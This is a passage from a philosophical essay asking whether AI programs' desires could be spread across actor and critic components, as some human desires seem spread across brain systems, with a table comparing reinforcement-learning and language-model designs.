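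Another discussion of brain-like AI shows that values can easily seem to be in both the actor and the critic. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that a critic may largely govern human behavior, and that engineers could read and edit a program's goals in its critic. A commenter replies that his reward circuitry would rate heroin highly if he tried it, so the fact that he doesn't value heroin must be stored in his actor.

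Even if the commenter is right, this shows only that different values are in different parts, not that one value is spread across them. A planner could also avoid heroin without a stored aversion. Byrnes gives the example of never smoking because he does not want to become addicted. A planner can predict that smoking would change its desires and reject the plan for that reason.

Byrnes's account of the human brain describes a kind of distributed desire. Several areas, including the amygdala and the ventral striatum, predict the consequences of a plan, such as whether it will involve eating a lot. The hypothalamus and brainstem use these predictions to rate the plan, adding points for food when the person is hungry and subtracting them when the person is too full. By the same reasoning, wanting a glass of water would take both a learned prediction that a plan leads to water and an innate mechanism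 that raises the plan's rating when the body needs water. If this hypothesis is right, the important division is between learned predictions and innate needs rather than between actor and critic.

### Which designs the human case bears on

The table compares the designs by what they use when they act. It assumes for the sake of argument that programs can have desires and that some human desires are spread across brain systems.

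| Design | What it uses when it acts | What the human case supports |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic with the critic discarded | Actor | Nothing about a desire spread across the two, because only one remains |
| Language model trained without a critic | One policy network | Nothing about an actor and a critic, although the network may contain value signals |
| Program with a critic but no actor | Critic | Nothing about a desire spread across the two |
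| Imitating actor with a critic that ranks its proposals | Both | The modest use, although the actor has learned nothing from reward |
| Planner with a value network | World model, values and often a policy | The modest use, by comparison with human planning |
| Actor-critic that goes on learning while in use | Actor, with the critic correcting it between actions | The modest use, and the strong use only if premise 2 is true |

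An actor-critic agent that keeps learning is the closest match to the brain as the original argument describes it. It keeps both its actor and its critic, the same error trains both, and its rewards come from its own experience. But the comparison could at most show that the agent has a *standing* desire spread across the two parts, because the critic contributes nothing to an action already under way.

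A program can move from the last row of the table to the first if its developer stops the learning and deletes the critic, yet its behavior may stay the same for a long time. Behavior alone therefore can't show whether the human case applies to a program. One also has to know which components are still running and whether rewards can still change them.
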